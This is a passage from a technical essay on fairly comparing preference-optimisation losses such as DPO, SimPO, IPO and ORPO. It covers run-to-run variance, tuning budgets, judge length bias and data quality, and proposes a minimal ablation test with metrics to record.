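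A larger search has more chances of a lucky run, which gives it an advantage even if it finds no better settings. Suppose every setting were equally good and scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of 12 runs would beat the average by about 2.3 points, and the best of 48 by about 3.1, so the method with the larger search would lead by about 0.8 points through chance alone.

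A standard deviation of 1.4 is realistic. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct with SimPO on three random seeds and got 30.4%, 30.9% and 33.0%. With that much variation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence. Their method, GAPO, beat SimPO on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 3.5 points, which is much more convincing than a win on one seed.

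Results vary less between runs in some setups. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained IPO and SimPO with five seeds each and found the results highly stable. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall. Two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and differed by 6.5 points at one level of difficulty.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint or a setting can also favour one method. Yuan and colleagues used validation loss, which is not comparable between values of β. If a policy's log-likelihood is 20 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, the same policy has a plain loss of 0.127 at β = 0.1 and 0.598 at β = 0.01.

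Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for evaluating models by win rate. They require an evaluation based on preference data to give a response more credit when people are more likely to prefer it, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that the only evaluations meeting both conditions are the win rate against a chosen opponent and versions of it that rescale the preference probabilities. Validation loss and ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset don't qualify, because the model may rarely produce the responses in that dataset.

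Cho and colleagues trained models with SimPO on 30% of the pairs, chosen either at random or for being especially sensitive to small changes in the model. Training on the sensitive pairs gave a slightly higher held-out ranking accuracy (61.8%, compared with 61.0% for random pairs) and a larger average score difference, but a lower score on AlpacaEval 2 (9.8%, compared with 12.8%).

### Response length, judges and data

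Response length can reverse a ranking. In the 2024 results for Mistral-Instruct, CPO's responses were 79% longer than DPO's. CPO had the higher raw win rate, 28.8% to DPO's 24.9%, but the lower one after correction for length, 23.8% to 26.8%. Arena-Hard normally has no length correction. When Jang and colleagues applied one, CPO's score fell from 20.3% to 16.5% and DPO's from 19.1% to 19.0%, which put DPO ahead.

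Correcting for length doesn't remove the judge's other biases. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares every answer with one of its own, so a method might gain by making a model write more like GPT-4 Turbo. It would help to detect this if a second judge from another developer were used and people compared a few hundred pairs of answers. The benchmark also has to be large enough to distinguish between methods. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, every Mistral-Instruct model scored between 6.2 and 6.6 out of 10, including the one without preference training.

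The ranking of methods also varies with the starting model and the source of the responses. ORPO beat RRHF by 3.1 points on Mistral-Base, which was trained on responses from other models, but trailed RRHF by 2.8 points on Llama-3-Instruct, which was trained on its own responses.

Better labels can matter more than a better loss. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a stronger reward model, DPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, a gain larger than SimPO's original lead of 4.4 points. With the new labels, SimPO still led by 5.5 points on that measure, but the two methods tied at 47.5% on the raw win rate. Raheja and Pochhi cite similar findings by Ivison and others, who improved results by 8% with better preference data and by 2.5% by switching from DPO to PPO.

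### What happens when every method gets the same tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), who also developed TR-DPO, is the fairest large comparison. It tested each of eight methods with at least six values of β and four learning rates. Within each setup, every method started from the same fine-tuned model.

The study also modified ORPO by removing its imitation term and multiplying its log odds by β. This version is the plain loss with length normalisation, except that it uses odds instead of probabilities. It is the closest method to the plain loss in the study.

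The table shows win rates (%) for the four methods that compare the two responses' scores. The summarization test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 500 Reddit posts. The Arena-Hard test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Summarization | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO, modified | 90.2 | 20.9 |

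The summarization scores differ by at most 1.4 points, about one standard error for a single score. The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of roughly ±2 points, so they don't clearly separate the methods either. On Mistral-7B, SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard and IPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2.

Four other methods raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately, without using the difference between them. These methods scored only 13.5% to 17.3% on Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the observed split was the most extreme on every metric at that size (p = 0.014). For a static dataset of pairs, comparing the two responses seems to matter more than how each one is scored.

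Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how much a single choice can change the result. In a separate experiment starting from a fine-tuned Llama model, ORPO's preference term alone scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 23.4%. Restoring the imitation term lowered ORPO's score to 13.4%. Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised modified ORPO's score by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 7.0 on summarization. Leaving β untuned in a rival method is therefore enough to make a new method look better by a typical published margin.

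When the starting model had seen only 1 to 5% of the usual fine-tuning data, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than the reference-free methods. A comparison that starts from a lightly fine-tuned model may therefore favour methods that use a reference model.

### A minimal test

A useful test compares the plain loss, the plain loss with each addition alone, the full method, and DPO. SimPO has two additions, so testing it takes five versions. All of them should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs the same number of times.

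Each version should also get the same number of tuning runs. Twelve runs are enough to try four learning rates with three values of β for the plain loss, and likewise for DPO. For a version with an extra constant, the developer can draw 12 combinations at random from its larger grid. The range for β should suit the score, because averages need much larger values than sums. If the best value lies at the end of a range, the developer should widen that range and give every version the same number of extra runs.

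The developer then picks each version's best setting by win rate on a few hundred prompts that are not in the final benchmark. Retraining that setting with three new seeds and reporting only the new runs removes the advantage of a lucky tuning run. Another useful check, from Gorbatovski and colleagues, is to compare the average of each method's three best settings as well as the single best.

The whole test takes 75 runs for SimPO. Jang and colleagues needed 1.5 hours for a SimPO run and 2 hours for a DPO run on 16 A100 GPUs, which would make the total about 120 hours. A smaller model would need less compute, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between methods at 3 billion parameters and clearer differences at 8 billion, so a test on a smaller model could miss a real effect.

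For the final comparison, a judge should compare the new method's answers directly with the plain loss's answers, seeing each pair in both orders. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of at most about 1.8 points, so a single run would need to win about 53.5% of the comparisons to be two standard errors above 50%.

### What to record and how to read it

Win rate shows whether a method is better, and other measurements help to explain why. They have to mean the same thing for every version:

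- **Held-out ranking accuracy**, using both summed and averaged log-likelihoods. Each method's own score would give figures that aren't comparable, because DPO's is relative to the reference.
- **The log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses**, recorded separately.
- **Response length**, on the benchmark's prompts.
- **KL divergence from the starting model**, estimated on the policy's own responses, because an estimate on held-out chosen responses can miss drift in the text that the policy actually writes.
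- **Win rate**, both raw and length-controlled.

The comparison should also include a test of an existing skill, such as mathematics. When Meng and colleagues added an imitation term to SimPO, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy rises, but win rate and both log-likelihoods fall | Probability is moving to text outside the pairs | An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate |
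| Raw win rate and length rise, but the length-controlled rate doesn't | The judge prefers longer answers | Comparing answers of similar length |
| Win rate and KL divergence both rise | The addition may only make training more aggressive | A plain-loss run with the same KL divergence |
| One addition alone matches the full method | The other additions are unnecessary | Removing them |
| The full method beats the plain loss but ties with DPO | The additions may do the same job as a reference model | Comparing memory use and retained skills |
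| The lead changes sign between seeds | The difference is small or absent | More seeds |

A better method should have a higher win rate than the plain loss at the same KL divergence. Suppose a model trained with the plain loss beats the starting model 54% of the time at a KL divergence of 5, and a model trained with a new method beats it 60% of the time at 12. The difference may come from more aggressive training rather than a better loss, since a higher learning rate might bring the plain loss to 60% as well. Plotting win rate against KL divergence for all the tuning runs allows a comparison at equal KL divergence without extra training.

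A tie is also informative if the test could have detected a difference large enough to matter. With three seeds per version and the variation that Cho and colleagues found, the standard error of the difference in AlpacaEval 2 scores is about 1.1 points, so the test can detect a gap of a little over 2 points. Detecting a 1-point gap to the same standard would take about 15 seeds per version.
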